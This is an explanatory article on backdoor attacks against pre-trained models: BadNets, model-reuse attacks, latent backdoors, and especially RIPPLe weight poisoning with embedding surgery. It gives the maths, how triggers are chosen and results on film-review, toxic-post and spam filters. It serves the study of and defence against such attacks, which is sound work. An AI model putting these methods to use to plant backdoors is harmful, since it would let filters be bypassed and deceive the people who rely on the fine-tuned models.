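# Backdoor attacks on pre-trained models that depend on knowing the downstream task

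## What is a backdoor in a pre-trained model, and what must the attacker know about the task?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd word in a text or a sticker in a photograph. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Instead of training a large model from scratch, most users download a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on broad data, and adapt it to their own task, called the downstream task. An attacker who plants a backdoor before the model is released can therefore target these users without access to their data or computers. However, the attacker cannot see the finished system, and several of the best-known attacks work only if the attacker guesses correctly about the downstream task, its labels or how the user will adapt the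 model.

### How users adapt a pre-trained model

A company that wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative might start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 after training it on a large body of unlabelled text (pre-training). The company adds a small classification layer with two outputs on top of BERT and continues training on labelled reviews. This further training on the downstream task is called fine-tuning, and with BERT it usually changes every weight in the model.

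A second company wants the camera at its door to recognise 65 employees. It starts from VGG-Face, a 16-layer image network whose makers trained it on 2.6 million photographs of some 2,600 people, none of them employees. The usual procedure in such cases retrains only some of the layers. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Regula Sub-rosa*, the paper that introduced the "latent backdoor". The user copies the first N−1 layers of an N-layer network, adds a new last layer for the new classes, and trains only the last N−K layers. The first K layers are frozen, which means their weights don't change. For the face recogniser K is 14, so the user trains only the last two layers. Yao and colleagues call the released model the teacher and the user's model the student. The student starts from the teacher's weights, but it doesn't learn to imitate the teacher's outputs, as it would in knowledge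 distillation.

Both procedures are forms of transfer learning. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) observed that the first layer of an image network tends to contain detectors for edges and colour blobs, which are useful for almost any dataset, while the last layers are specific to the original task. A user with few photographs can therefore freeze the early layers to save data and computing time. According to *SNIFF* (2020), full fine-tuning is more common when the new task differs a lot from the old one and there is enough data.

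### Trigger, target class and the two measures

The attacker chooses a trigger and a target class, the label they want triggered inputs to receive. For the film reviews, the trigger might be the meaningless word "cf" and the target class "positive". For the door camera, the trigger might be a small printed square and the target class one particular employee, so anybody carrying the square could enter as that employee. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) demonstrate the film review case in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. Their poisoned classifier gave a sentence about a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% probability of being positive, which rose to 100% when they inserted "cf". Weight poisoning plants a backdoor by changing a model's weights before release, whereas data poisoning does it by slipping altered examples into training data. An attacker can combine them by training on poisoned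 data and then releasing the weights.

Two measures describe the result. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and it tells the attacker whether the user is likely to notice anything. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the target class. *BITE* (2022), a paper on a later text attack, counts only inputs whose true label is some other class, and so do Kurita and colleagues, who call their figure the label flip rate:

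$$\text{label flip rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs from other classes that the model puts in the target class}}{\text{all triggered inputs from other classes}}$$

Without this restriction, a flawless classifier with no backdoor would have a 50% "success rate" towards "positive" if half of the test reviews were positive.

Even an unpoisoned model can have a label flip rate above zero, because clean models make mistakes too. Kurita and colleagues inserted their trigger words into negative film-review sentences and ran them through a clean BERT classifier, which labelled 4.2% of them positive. In their two other tasks, the clean model labelled 7.3% of toxic posts harmless and 0.4% of spam legitimate. These baselines also depend on the fine-tuning settings. With larger weight updates and fewer examples per update, the clean model's rate rose to 6.3% for film reviews and 13.9% for toxic posts.

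Some attacks look weaker once the clean model's flip rate is subtracted. Simple data poisoning with reviews from another website had a flip rate of 14.5% in the first setting, about ten points above a clean model. In the second setting, two of the attacks reached only 10.3%, four points above the clean model's 6.3%, so they barely count as backdoors. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) makes the general criticism that the attack success rate attributes every misclassified input to the backdoor, although other causes contribute. The remedy is to run the same triggered inputs through a clean model and subtract its misclassification rate. This correction hardly matters when the success rate is near 100%, but it matters a good deal for the weak or partly erased backdoors that fine-tuning tends to leave behind.

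### Why the attacker's position is difficult

A classifier of this kind has two parts. A feature extractor f turns the input x into an embedding, which is a vector that represents x. A classification layer g then turns the embedding into a label, so the output is g(f(x)). The attacker releases f, and the user creates g afterwards.

So the layer that will contain the target class does not exist yet when the attacker is at work. BERT as released has no output for "positive", and VGG-Face has none for the employee. The attacker therefore can't use standard data poisoning, which stamps the trigger on training examples and relabels them as the target class. Instead, the attacker has to make the model give a triggered input an embedding that the user's future classification layer will classify as the target class, which requires some idea of what that class will look like.

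The other difficulty is that the user's training changes weights that the backdoor depends on. Training a model on something new can make it lose behaviour it learned earlier. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and here it helps the user because it can remove the backdoor. The backdoor has to work after fine-tuning, which the attacker can neither run nor observe. Rare triggers help somewhat. Kurita and colleagues avoid common words such as "the", partly because fine-tuning would probably overwrite a backdoor attached to a word that appears often in the user's data.

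How much a model forgets depends on what the new training contains. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested a backdoor in sentiment classification on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After the researchers updated the whole model on mathematics and programming problems, the backdoor's attack success rate was 67% and accuracy on sentiment had fallen to 81%. When they mixed clean sentiment data back into the training, accuracy rose to about 88% and the attack success rate to 100%. Freezing some of the parameters also kept the backdoor fully intact. In this experiment, the backdoor faded along with the model's skill at sentiment classification, and measures that preserved the skill also preserved the backdoor.

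### BadNets and the Swedish traffic signs

Backdoor attacks on deep networks go back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Its main setting is simpler than the one above because the attacker trains the network that the victim will use. Gu et al. poisoned the training data of a US traffic sign classifier by adding images of signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned images. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

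They then tested what happens when a user retrains such a network. They used a version that gave triggered signs a random wrong label and classified only 1.3% of triggered US signs correctly. The user in the experiment wanted to classify Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. The user kept the convolutional layers (the early, image-processing part), replaced the three fully connected layers at the end, and trained these from scratch on clean Swedish images. The resulting networks had the following accuracies:

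| Swedish classifier built from | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered the backdoored classifier's accuracy by 13.3 points and the clean classifier's by 2.5, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11 points. Its effect survived the retraining but was much weaker. The network's activations may explain why. Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present, and they still did so in the Swedish classifier because the retraining did not change that layer. But the new layers were trained on clean images, which did not activate those neurons, so the training never linked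 them to a particular Swedish class. The trigger therefore caused errors without directing the classifier to a label the attacker had chosen.

Gu and colleagues strengthened the effect by multiplying the weights that feed these neurons. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from the version amplified 20 times (45.1% against the honest classifier's 70.2%). That version's clean accuracy was 4.4 points below the honest classifier's, which a user who compared models might notice. Averages also don't show how much a sticker lowers accuracy without any backdoor. On Swedish warning signs, the honest classifier's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 50.8% when the square was present.

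### Model-reuse attacks

A year later, *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described an attack that could cause misclassification into a chosen class, but with a much narrower trigger. The trigger is one specific input, such as the attacker's own photograph, together with slightly noisy or blurred versions of it. The attacker also needs a single reference image of the person to impersonate.

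The attacker first makes many noisy copies of both images, keeping the parts that matter for recognition intact. For each feature i in the embedding, the attacker computes a score s_i = μ_i/σ_i, the mean value over the copies divided by the spread. Features with a high absolute score are large and stable, and a later classifier will probably rely on them. The attacker then changes weights in one layer of the feature extractor, choosing those that move the trigger's embedding towards the reference image's on these features but have little effect on the reference image's own embedding. The attacker repeats this until the trigger's embedding stops changing. The attacker never uses the victim's dataset or knows how many classes it has.

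Ji and colleagues altered VGG-Face, then adapted it for face verification on a set of 500 people by fine-tuning the whole system. In 97% of attempts, each with its own trigger image and altered model, the system identified the trigger image as the chosen person. Accuracy on other images differed by 0.3 points from that of a system built on the unaltered model. Because the 97% is a share of attempts, it is not comparable to an attack success rate measured on many inputs to a single model. One model can carry several triggers, but the attack then succeeds less often. In a skin-cancer classifier, ten embedded images all received their chosen labels in 90% of attempts, compared with 98% for one image.

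Their experiments with a speech recogniser also showed that overwriting depends on which layer is changed. Changes to early layers had to be large and damaged accuracy, while changes close to the output were small and precise, but fine-tuning overwrote them. Changing a middle layer worked best.

Neither work gave the attacker a pattern that could be added to any input and still force a chosen class after the user's training. Yao and colleagues sought such a pattern for image classifiers with the latent backdoor, and Kurita and colleagues sought one for text classifiers with their RIPPLe method.

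### Four things an attacker may or may not know

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts attackers into white-box, who have access to the user's training data and model; grey-box, who know the architecture and the task but not the data or the fine-tuning method; and black-box. It also separates task-specific attacks, which require knowledge of the downstream task, from task-agnostic attacks, which supposedly do not. These categories are rather coarse for attacks on pre-trained models, because an attacker can know a lot about one aspect of the user's setup, such as the label set, and nothing about others, such as the data, the layers that the user trains or the training settings.

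Knowing the label set means knowing that the target class will exist downstream. This is likely for film reviews, since nearly every sentiment classifier has a "positive" label, but less certain for face recognition, where the target is a particular person. Yao and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that makes anyone with a certain tattoo pass for Elon Musk, which has no effect until somebody, say Tesla, builds a recogniser that includes him. Ji and colleagues assume very little about the victim's system, but their targeted attacks still require the person in the reference image to be one of that system's classes.

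Kurita and colleagues distinguish two settings by the data the attacker has. Under full data knowledge, the attacker has the user's fine-tuning dataset, which is plausible when the user chooses a public one. Under domain shift, the attacker has only a proxy, such as product reviews in place of film reviews. For the latent backdoor, the attacker needs samples of the target class, but not the user's photographs or access to the training. If the target is a public figure, the attacker can find samples with an image search.

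The weights that carry the backdoor change only if the user trains the layers that contain them. Yao and colleagues assume that the user follows the instructions published with the model. This is more plausible because the attacker writes those instructions, but the user still may not follow them. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a newer attack on image models, treats fine-tuning the full model as more realistic.

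The training settings include the size of the weight updates, the number of examples per update, the optimiser and the length of training. The design of the new layers also counts as a setting, because the user chooses it as freely as the rest. Kurita and colleagues assume that the attacker knows none of the optimisation details, although their results depended on some of them. For the skin-cancer classifier of Ji and colleagues, the length of training made no further difference after about 400 passes through the data, but the design of the new layers did. The attack's success rate was 99% when the user added plain fully connected layers and 80% when one of them was convolutional.

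## How does RIPPLe make a backdoor survive fine-tuning?

RIPPLe is a way of choosing the weights that an attacker releases, so that the victim's later fine-tuning does little damage to the backdoor. The attacker works with two losses, which are measures of error that training reduces. The poisoning loss L_P is low when the model gives triggered inputs a high probability of belonging to the target class. The fine-tuning loss L_FT is low when the model labels the victim's clean examples correctly. Kurita and colleagues write FT(θ) for the weights that the victim ends up with after fine-tuning from the weights θ, and they state the attacker's problem as

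$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta))$$

The attacker looks for the weights θ_P that will have the lowest poisoning loss after the victim fine-tunes them. A classifier built from θ_P must also do about as well on clean inputs as one built from the unpoisoned weights.

RIPPLe's attacker changes the pre-trained weights before the victim fine-tunes them, and never touches the fine-tuned model. Later papers sometimes describe it as an attack on models that are already fine-tuned. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, list it in one place among attacks on "fine-tuned language models", and Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, write of "poisoning the fine-tuned models" when they adopt the same setting. The wording probably comes from Kurita and colleagues, who use the heading "Backdoor Attacks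 on Fine-tuned Models". The confusion is understandable because the attacker does use labelled task data. Both losses need labels and a classification layer, so the attacker has to attach such a layer and train on something like the victim's task, using the task loss as a stand-in for the victim's later fine-tuning.

### A training run inside a training run

If fine-tuning means minimising L_FT, the attacker's problem contains one minimisation inside another:

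$$\theta_P = \arg\min L_P\big(\arg\min L_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

This is a bi-level optimisation problem. The inner level is the victim's fine-tuning, which starts from the weights the attacker released. The outer level is the attacker's search for a good starting point. The notation is slightly loose, because a true minimum of L_FT would not depend on the starting weights, and the attacker could not influence the result. The attack is possible because fine-tuning is short and ends near its starting point.

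Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, computes how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Here the attacker would need to know how the final poisoning loss changes with each released weight. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)) = J_{FT}(\theta)^{T}\,\nabla L_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta))$$

where the matrix J_FT records how every final weight responds to a change in every released weight. To compute this product exactly, the attacker would have to work backwards through every update of the victim's training. In the experiments of Kurita and colleagues, the victim goes through the data three times in batches of 32. The usual film review dataset has about 67,000 training examples, which makes roughly 6,300 updates. *BrainWash* (2023), a paper on poisoning models that learn several tasks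 in sequence, calls problems of this kind intractable for the same reason. It replaces the full inner training run with a few steps, and in all its experiments with a single one. RIPPLe's attacker has the further problem of not knowing the victim's learning rate (the size of each step) or optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps).

The simplest approach is to ignore the inner level and minimise L_P(θ), which amounts to training on poisoned data and releasing the result. Kurita and colleagues use this as their baseline and call it BadNet, after the earlier attack. However, L_P(θ) measures the backdoor before fine-tuning. Two sets of weights can have equally low poisoning losses, but the backdoor may survive the victim's training in only one of them, and minimising L_P(θ) does not favour that one. It can also damage what the model learned in pre-training, so that the victim's classifier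 performs worse on clean inputs.

### What one fine-tuning step does to the backdoor

RIPPLe falls between the exact problem and the baseline. It takes account of fine-tuning, but only of its first step. With learning rate η, that step moves the weights from θ_P to θ_P − η∇L_FT(θ_P). A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope there, gives the resulting change in the poisoning loss:

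$$L_P\big(\theta_P-\eta\nabla L_{FT}(\theta_P)\big)-L_P(\theta_P) = -\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta_P)^{T}\nabla L_{FT}(\theta_P)+O(\eta^2)$$

The last term stands for effects that shrink with the square of the learning rate. The remaining term depends on the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the inner product is positive, the gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step that lowers the fine-tuning loss also lowers the poisoning loss. If it is negative, the victim's step raises the poisoning loss and weakens the backdoor.

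Suppose a model has only two weights, the poisoning gradient is (2, 1), the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The victim's step adds 0.1 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The poisoning loss rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, so it changes by about 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The formula gives the same answer, because the inner product is 2×(−1) + 1×1 = −1 and −0.1 × (−1) = 0.1. If the fine-tuning gradient is (1, 1) instead, the inner product is 3 and the poisoning loss falls by about 0.3, so the victim strengthens the backdoor by training on clean data.

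RIPPLe stands for "restricted inner product poison learning". The attacker trains on the poisoning loss plus a penalty for negative inner products:

$$L_P(\theta)+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\,-\nabla L_P(\theta)^{T}\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) have an inner product of −1, so the penalty is λ × 1. The gradients (2, 1) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 3, so the penalty is zero, as it would be if the inner product were 300. The penalty therefore discourages conflict between the gradients but does not reward strong agreement.

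The same penalty helps protect clean accuracy. The inner product of the two gradients is symmetric, so it also indicates how a step on the poisoning loss changes the fine-tuning loss. Where the gradients conflict, the attacker's training makes the model worse at the clean task. Kurita and colleagues attribute both the overwritten backdoor and the degraded classifier to this conflict. They also mix triggered and clean examples in the poisoning data so that the model doesn't learn to predict the target class for everything.

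Too much weight on the penalty can prevent the attack. Kurita and colleagues chose this weight, λ, using film reviews, but with that value their model never learned the backdoor in the spam task, and they had to reduce λ by a factor of 10,000.

### The term that the attack leaves out

To minimise the penalised loss, the attacker needs the gradient of the penalty, which already contains gradients. This brings in second derivatives. Let g_P and g_FT be the gradients of the two losses, and H_P and H_FT their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. Where the inner product is negative, the gradient of the penalty is

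$$-\lambda\,(H_P\,g_{FT}+H_{FT}\,g_P)$$

Kurita and colleagues treat the fine-tuning gradient as a constant, which removes the term H_FT g_P. They keep H_P g_FT because the penalty would have no effect on training without it. The attacker adjusts the direction of the poisoning gradient to reduce its conflict with the fine-tuning gradient, ignoring that the fine-tuning gradient also changes direction as the weights change. They report that this simplification did no harm in preliminary experiments, and they used it throughout.

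The idea comes from meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) analysed a meta-learning method called MAML and a simpler version that leaves out some second derivatives. For one training step on a loss L₁, followed by an evaluation on a loss L₂, the simpler version's gradient is g₂ − ηH₂g₁ to first order in η. If L₁ is the fine-tuning loss and L₂ the poisoning loss, this becomes g_P − ηH_P g_FT. RIPPLe's gradient is g_P − λH_P g_FT when the inner product is negative and g_P otherwise. The two gradients differ only in the multiplier and in RIPPLe's condition on the inner product, and Kurita and colleagues acknowledge the relationship in a footnote.

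However, omitting this term is harder to justify for RIPPLe than for meta-learning. In the analysis by Nichol and colleagues, L₁ and L₂ come from random batches of the same task. The omitted term therefore equals the remaining one on average, so dropping it halves the effect without changing its direction. In RIPPLe, the poisoning loss and the fine-tuning loss are different functions, so the average of H_FT g_P need not point the same way as that of H_P g_FT. The preliminary experiments therefore support omitting the term, but the theory does not.

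### Whose fine-tuning loss?

The penalty contains the victim's loss L_FT, and how accurately the attacker can compute it depends on their data. Under full data knowledge, the attacker can calculate L_FT on the victim's own examples. Kurita and colleagues regard this setting as an upper bound on what the attack can do, and defend it with the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not rely on secrecy. Even with this data, if the victim starts with a new, randomly initialized classification layer, the first gradients that reach the pre-trained weights will differ from those the attacker calculated.

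Under domain shift, the attacker replaces L_FT with a loss computed on a proxy dataset. To attack a classifier of short film review sentences, Kurita and colleagues used longer film reviews from IMDb, business reviews from Yelp or product reviews from Amazon. For a classifier of toxic posts, they used two other collections of online comments. For a spam classifier trained on emails from the energy company Enron, they used Lingspam, a collection built around a linguistics mailing list.

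A proxy can give the inner product the wrong sign. Take the poisoning gradient (2, 1) again, and let the proxy's gradient be (1, 1) while the victim's real gradient is (−1, 1). The attacker computes an inner product of 3, so there is no penalty, but the real inner product is −1 and the victim's step raises the poisoning loss by 0.1. The derivation does not bound how often this happens. The frequency depends on how similar the two tasks are, and the experiments can test it only for the pairs of datasets they include.

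The survey *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) says RIPPLe needs only "minimal knowledge of downstream datasets or fine-tuning processes". This is fair for the fine-tuning process, because the sign of the inner product is the same for every learning rate. But it understates the data requirements. The attacker needs to know the task, which must include the target class, and needs labelled examples from that task or a closely related one.

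### Embedding surgery

The penalty would work for images as well as text. Embedding surgery, the other half of the attack, works only for text because it changes a language model's table of embeddings, which has one for each word or word fragment. The model looks up these embeddings first, and all later processing depends on them. Kurita and colleagues replace the embedding of a trigger such as "cf" with one that resembles those of strongly positive words. They call the combination of RIPPLe and embedding surgery RIPPLES.

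The attacker first chooses words associated with the target class. A simple classifier (logistic regression on word counts) gives each word i a weight w_i, which is high if the word is evidence for the target class. The attacker then computes a score:

$$s_i=\frac{w_i}{\log\!\left(\dfrac{D}{\alpha+\mathrm{freq}(i)}\right)}$$

Here D is the size of the training corpus, freq(i) is the word's frequency in it, and α is a small constant, set to 1. The denominator shrinks as a word becomes more common, so the formula favours common words. Suppose that in 10,000 restaurant reviews "delicious" has a weight of 2.0 and a frequency of 99, while "great" has a weight of 1.5 and a frequency of 999. Their scores are 2.0/4.6 = 0.43 and 1.5/2.3 = 0.65, so "great" ranks higher despite its lower weight. Kurita and colleagues conjecture that common words are more likely to mean the same thing in other kinds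 of review, which matters under domain shift.

Next, the attacker fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on clean data and takes the embeddings of the ten highest-scoring words from it. Their average is the replacement embedding:

$$v_{\text{replace}}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}v_i$$

An average depends less on the peculiarities of any single word and is more likely to capture what the ten words have in common. Under domain shift, the attacker also has to train this copy on the proxy data.

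Finally, the attacker overwrites each trigger word's embedding in the original pre-trained model with the replacement embedding, then starts RIPPLe from this modified model. All the trigger words now have the same embedding, which resembles a blend of "great", "excellent" and "wonderful".

The victim's own training then helps the attacker. Clean film reviews are full of words like "great", so a classifier has to learn that such words indicate a positive review, and what it learns about their embeddings largely applies to "cf" as well. This works even if the attacker has never seen the classification layer. In the Swedish traffic sign experiment, by contrast, clean images never activated the trigger's neurons.

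The words the scoring formula selected also show how much the method depends on the proxy. It selected "great", "excellent", "wonderful" and the number 7 (presumably from ratings out of ten) from IMDb, and "delicious" from Yelp. These lists are mostly general praise. Legitimate email has no such general vocabulary. The Enron list included "vince", "louise", "2001" and "attached", while the Lingspam list included "language", "linguistics" and several punctuation marks. A trigger that resembles "linguistics" would not obviously mark email as legitimate at Enron, an energy company.

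The order of the two methods also matters. In the harsher of their two fine-tuning settings, Kurita and colleagues measured label flip rates of 50% to 63% for film reviews when embedding surgery came before RIPPLe, and 26% to 38% when it came after. Presumably, RIPPLe fits the rest of the network to the embeddings it starts with, so replacing them later undoes some of that fitting.

### Why rare triggers hardly change

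An embedding affects the loss only when its word appears in the input. If "cf" never occurs in the victim's data, the gradient for its embedding is zero, and the embedding stays as the attacker left it, apart from weight decay (which shrinks all weights slightly at each step). If the word occurs a few times, the embedding changes a little. Kurita and colleagues chose five fragments, including "cf", "mn" and "bb", each occurring fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books.

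Measurements by Zhang and colleagues support the link between a word's frequency and how much its embedding changes. They compared the embeddings of the original BERT with those of a copy trained on poisoned film reviews, and found that the distance an embedding moved grew roughly with the logarithm of the word's frequency in normal text. The distance divided by that logarithm was below 0.1 for ordinary words but 0.44 for the trigger, because the poisoned data contained the trigger far more often than normal text does. A victim's clean data hardly contains the trigger at all, so fine-tuning does little to move its embedding back.

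Rarity may not be the only thing that helps a trigger survive fine-tuning. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tested a different attack with trigger words that appeared between 128 and 40,124 times in the victim's 8,000 training examples. The backdoor attached to "the" survived fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, while "great" and "bad" lost much of their effect and had to be inserted more often. The paper speculates that training for sentiment changes how the model treats sentiment words but not how it treats "the". If so, an attacker needs a word whose treatment won't change much during fine-tuning, and rare words are a safe choice. A common trigger would still be impractical for RIPPLe because it would activate the backdoor in ordinary sentences and reveal it.

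A stable embedding protects only the first stage of the computation. As Li and colleagues point out, fine-tuning still changes the deeper layers that turn the embedding into a label, which can remove the backdoor.

### How much can one step guarantee?

The argument for the penalty covers only a single, very small step from one point. Even for that step, it omits the effect of the poisoning loss's curvature, ½η² g_FTᵀ H_P g_FT. In the example with gradients (2, 1) and (1, 1), the predicted fall in the loss was 0.3. If the curvature is c in every direction, the omitted term adds 0.01c. The fall disappears at c = 30, and at higher curvature the step weakens the backdoor even though the penalty is zero. Because this term grows with the square of the learning rate, the argument should get weaker as the victim takes larger steps, and RIPPLES did flip fewer labels at a higher learning rate.

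The penalty also has less effect as the attacker's training approaches a minimum of the poisoning loss. At an exact minimum, which real training doesn't reach, g_P is zero, so its inner product with the victim's gradient is also zero. The effect of fine-tuning on the poisoning loss then depends on curvature, which can only raise the loss near a minimum. The penalty's main effect is probably to steer the attacker's training away from regions where the two tasks conflict.

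The derivation also assumes that the victim's optimiser moves directly against the gradient, but Kurita and colleagues mostly fine-tuned with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately. Adam's first step is about the same size for every weight, and the gradient determines only its sign. Suppose the poisoning gradient is (2, 1) and the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 3). Their inner product is +1, so there is no penalty. But Adam treats the fine-tuning gradient roughly as (−1, 1), which makes the inner product −1, so the poisoning loss rises. This made little difference in their one direct comparison on film reviews, where RIPPLES flipped every label with both Adam and plain gradient descent.

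After the first step, the victim is at a new point with new gradients. Nichol and colleagues warn that their expansion holds only when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is small. Still, their formula for longer runs suggests that RIPPLe's penalty could account for more than one step. If the fine-tuning gradient stayed the same for k steps, the multiplier in front of H_P g_FT would be about ηk instead of η. For film reviews, Kurita and colleagues used a λ that was 5,000 times the victim's learning rate, so their penalty roughly corresponds to 5,000 identical steps. However, they found this value by tuning, not from this formula, and real gradients don't stay the same for that long. For spam, λ was only half the learning rate, so the penalty corresponded to less than one step.

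Later experiments suggest that a backdoor's survival depends on how strongly the poisoning and clean gradients agree, as well as on whether they conflict. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* compared two triggers in a language model by the cosine similarity of these gradients, which is their inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. An ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. A trigger optimised for agreement between the gradients had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. A penalty like RIPPLe's would have been zero for both triggers, because both similarities are positive. The comparison with RIPPLe is not exact, because these gradients were taken with respect to the embeddings in the model's last layer and not the weights, and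 two triggers are a small sample.

Attackers can also simulate more of the victim's training, and general work on bi-level problems suggests that this should help. In an image experiment in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018), the error in the outer gradient shrank exponentially as the calculation included more inner steps, as long as a regularisation term kept the inner solution close to a fixed point. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models with up to three billion parameters. Their attack has no trigger word, since the fine-tuning itself activates the unwanted behaviour, but like Kurita and colleagues, they aim to minimise a harmful loss after the victim's training. At each update, the attacker simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning, measures the harmful loss at the end, and applies the resulting gradient to the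 original weights as if J_FT were the identity matrix. Simulating more steps made the attack stronger, and the behaviour appeared in many of the models that victims fine-tuned for 2,000 steps.

Gloaguen and colleagues also found that the simulated training worked best on broad, general data, and that choosing data similar to the victim's gave no improvement. RIPPLe needs its proxy data both to simulate the victim's training realistically and to teach the model which inputs belong to the target class. RIPPLES also uses the data to determine which words the trigger should resemble.

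## How well did RIPPLe work, and what defeated it?

RIPPLe worked almost perfectly on film reviews, fairly well on toxic posts and poorly on spam. A moderate increase in the victim's learning rate made the backdoor much less effective. Kurita and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2020 on BERT-base, which has about 110 million weights.

The victim's three datasets are SST-2 (film review sentences), OffensEval (toxic posts) and Enron (spam). The attacker wants triggered inputs to be classified as positive, harmless or legitimate, so in two of the three tasks the backdoor gets unwanted text past a filter. Kurita and colleagues used five rare text fragments as triggers. They inserted one into each film review sentence, three into each post and 30 into each Enron example, which is about one for every 11 words in all three datasets. An Enron example is a chain of several emails, so each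 message would contain far fewer than 30 fragments, making them less conspicuous.

They tuned the attack on IMDb reviews, accepting only settings that lowered clean accuracy by at most two points, and reused these settings for every task except spam. The baseline is plain training on poisoned data. They report clean accuracy for film reviews and macro F1 for the other tasks. For each class, F1 combines the share of its members that the model identifies with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores, weighting every class equally, so a model can't score well by always predicting the more common class.

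Each cell below gives the label flip rate followed by the clean score, both in percent.

| Task and attacker's data | Unpoisoned BERT | Plain poisoned training | RIPPLe | RIPPLES (with embedding surgery) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, victim's data | 4.2 / 92.9 | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.1 | 100 / 92.3 |
| Film reviews, IMDb | | 14.5 / 83.1 | 99.8 / 92.7 | 100 / 92.2 |
| Film reviews, Yelp | | 100 / 90.8 | 100 / 92.4 | 100 / 92.3 |
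| Film reviews, Amazon | | 100 / 91.4 | 100 / 92.2 | 100 / 92.4 |
| Toxic posts, victim's data | 7.3 / 80.2 | 99.2 / 78.3 | 100 / 79.3 | 100 / 79.3 |
| Toxic posts, Jigsaw comments | | 74.2 / 81.2 | 80.4 / 79.4 | 96.7 / 80.7 |
| Toxic posts, Twitter | | 79.5 / 77.3 | 87.1 / 79.7 | 100 / 80.9 |
| Spam, victim's data | 0.4 / 99.0 | 97.1 / 41.0 | 0.4 / 98.8 | 57.8 / 98.8 |
| Spam, Lingspam | | 97.3 / 41.0 | 24.5 / 68.1 | 60.5 / 68.8 |

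### Film reviews and toxic posts

On film reviews, RIPPLe and RIPPLES flipped the classification of nearly every negative sentence, whichever dataset the attacker used, and clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of unpoisoned BERT's. The trigger's position made no difference either, with a flip rate of 100% in all five runs that used different random positions.

However, plain poisoned training also reached 100% in three of the four cases, so the film-review results are weak evidence that an attacker needs the penalty. This baseline failed only with IMDb as the proxy, where it also damaged the classifier. Yet IMDb consists of film reviews and is the closest of the three proxies to the victim's task. When Kurita and colleagues repeated the experiment with XLNet, another language model of the time, the baseline reached 94.9% with IMDb but only 50.5% with Yelp. The failures therefore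 probably depend more on the particular model and training run than on the proxy. RIPPLES reached at least 99% in all four cases with XLNet, so its advantage in this setting may be reliability.

Kurita and colleagues also conclude that the penalty stops the poisoning from interfering with the clean task. The gap of almost ten points between RIPPLe and the baseline on IMDb supports this. The gap is 0.8 to 1.6 points in the other film review cases, and the standard SST-2 development set has only 872 sentences, so one point is about nine sentences. Kurita and colleagues report the same benefit for the other tasks, but when Jigsaw was the proxy for toxic posts, the baseline had a higher clean score than either version of the attack.

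The methods differed more on toxic posts. With the victim's own data, plain training, RIPPLe and RIPPLES all flipped at least 99% of them. With a proxy dataset, only RIPPLES stayed above 96%. Adding embedding surgery to RIPPLe raised the flip rate by 13 to 16 points, about twice the gain from adding the penalty to plain training. The words that the scoring formula chose from Jigsaw included "thank", "please" and "sorry". Polite words probably indicate a harmless post on most websites, which would explain why a trigger that resembled them still worked on the victim's data.

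### Why did spam resist the attack?

The attack was less effective on spam, even when the attacker had the victim's data. RIPPLe flipped 0.4% of spam emails, the same as unpoisoned BERT, so the fine-tuned model had no measurable backdoor. RIPPLES flipped 57.8% and lowered the clean score by only 0.2 points. Getting more than half of the triggered messages through a filter could be very useful to a spammer, but RIPPLES was far less reliable here than on film reviews, where it almost always worked.

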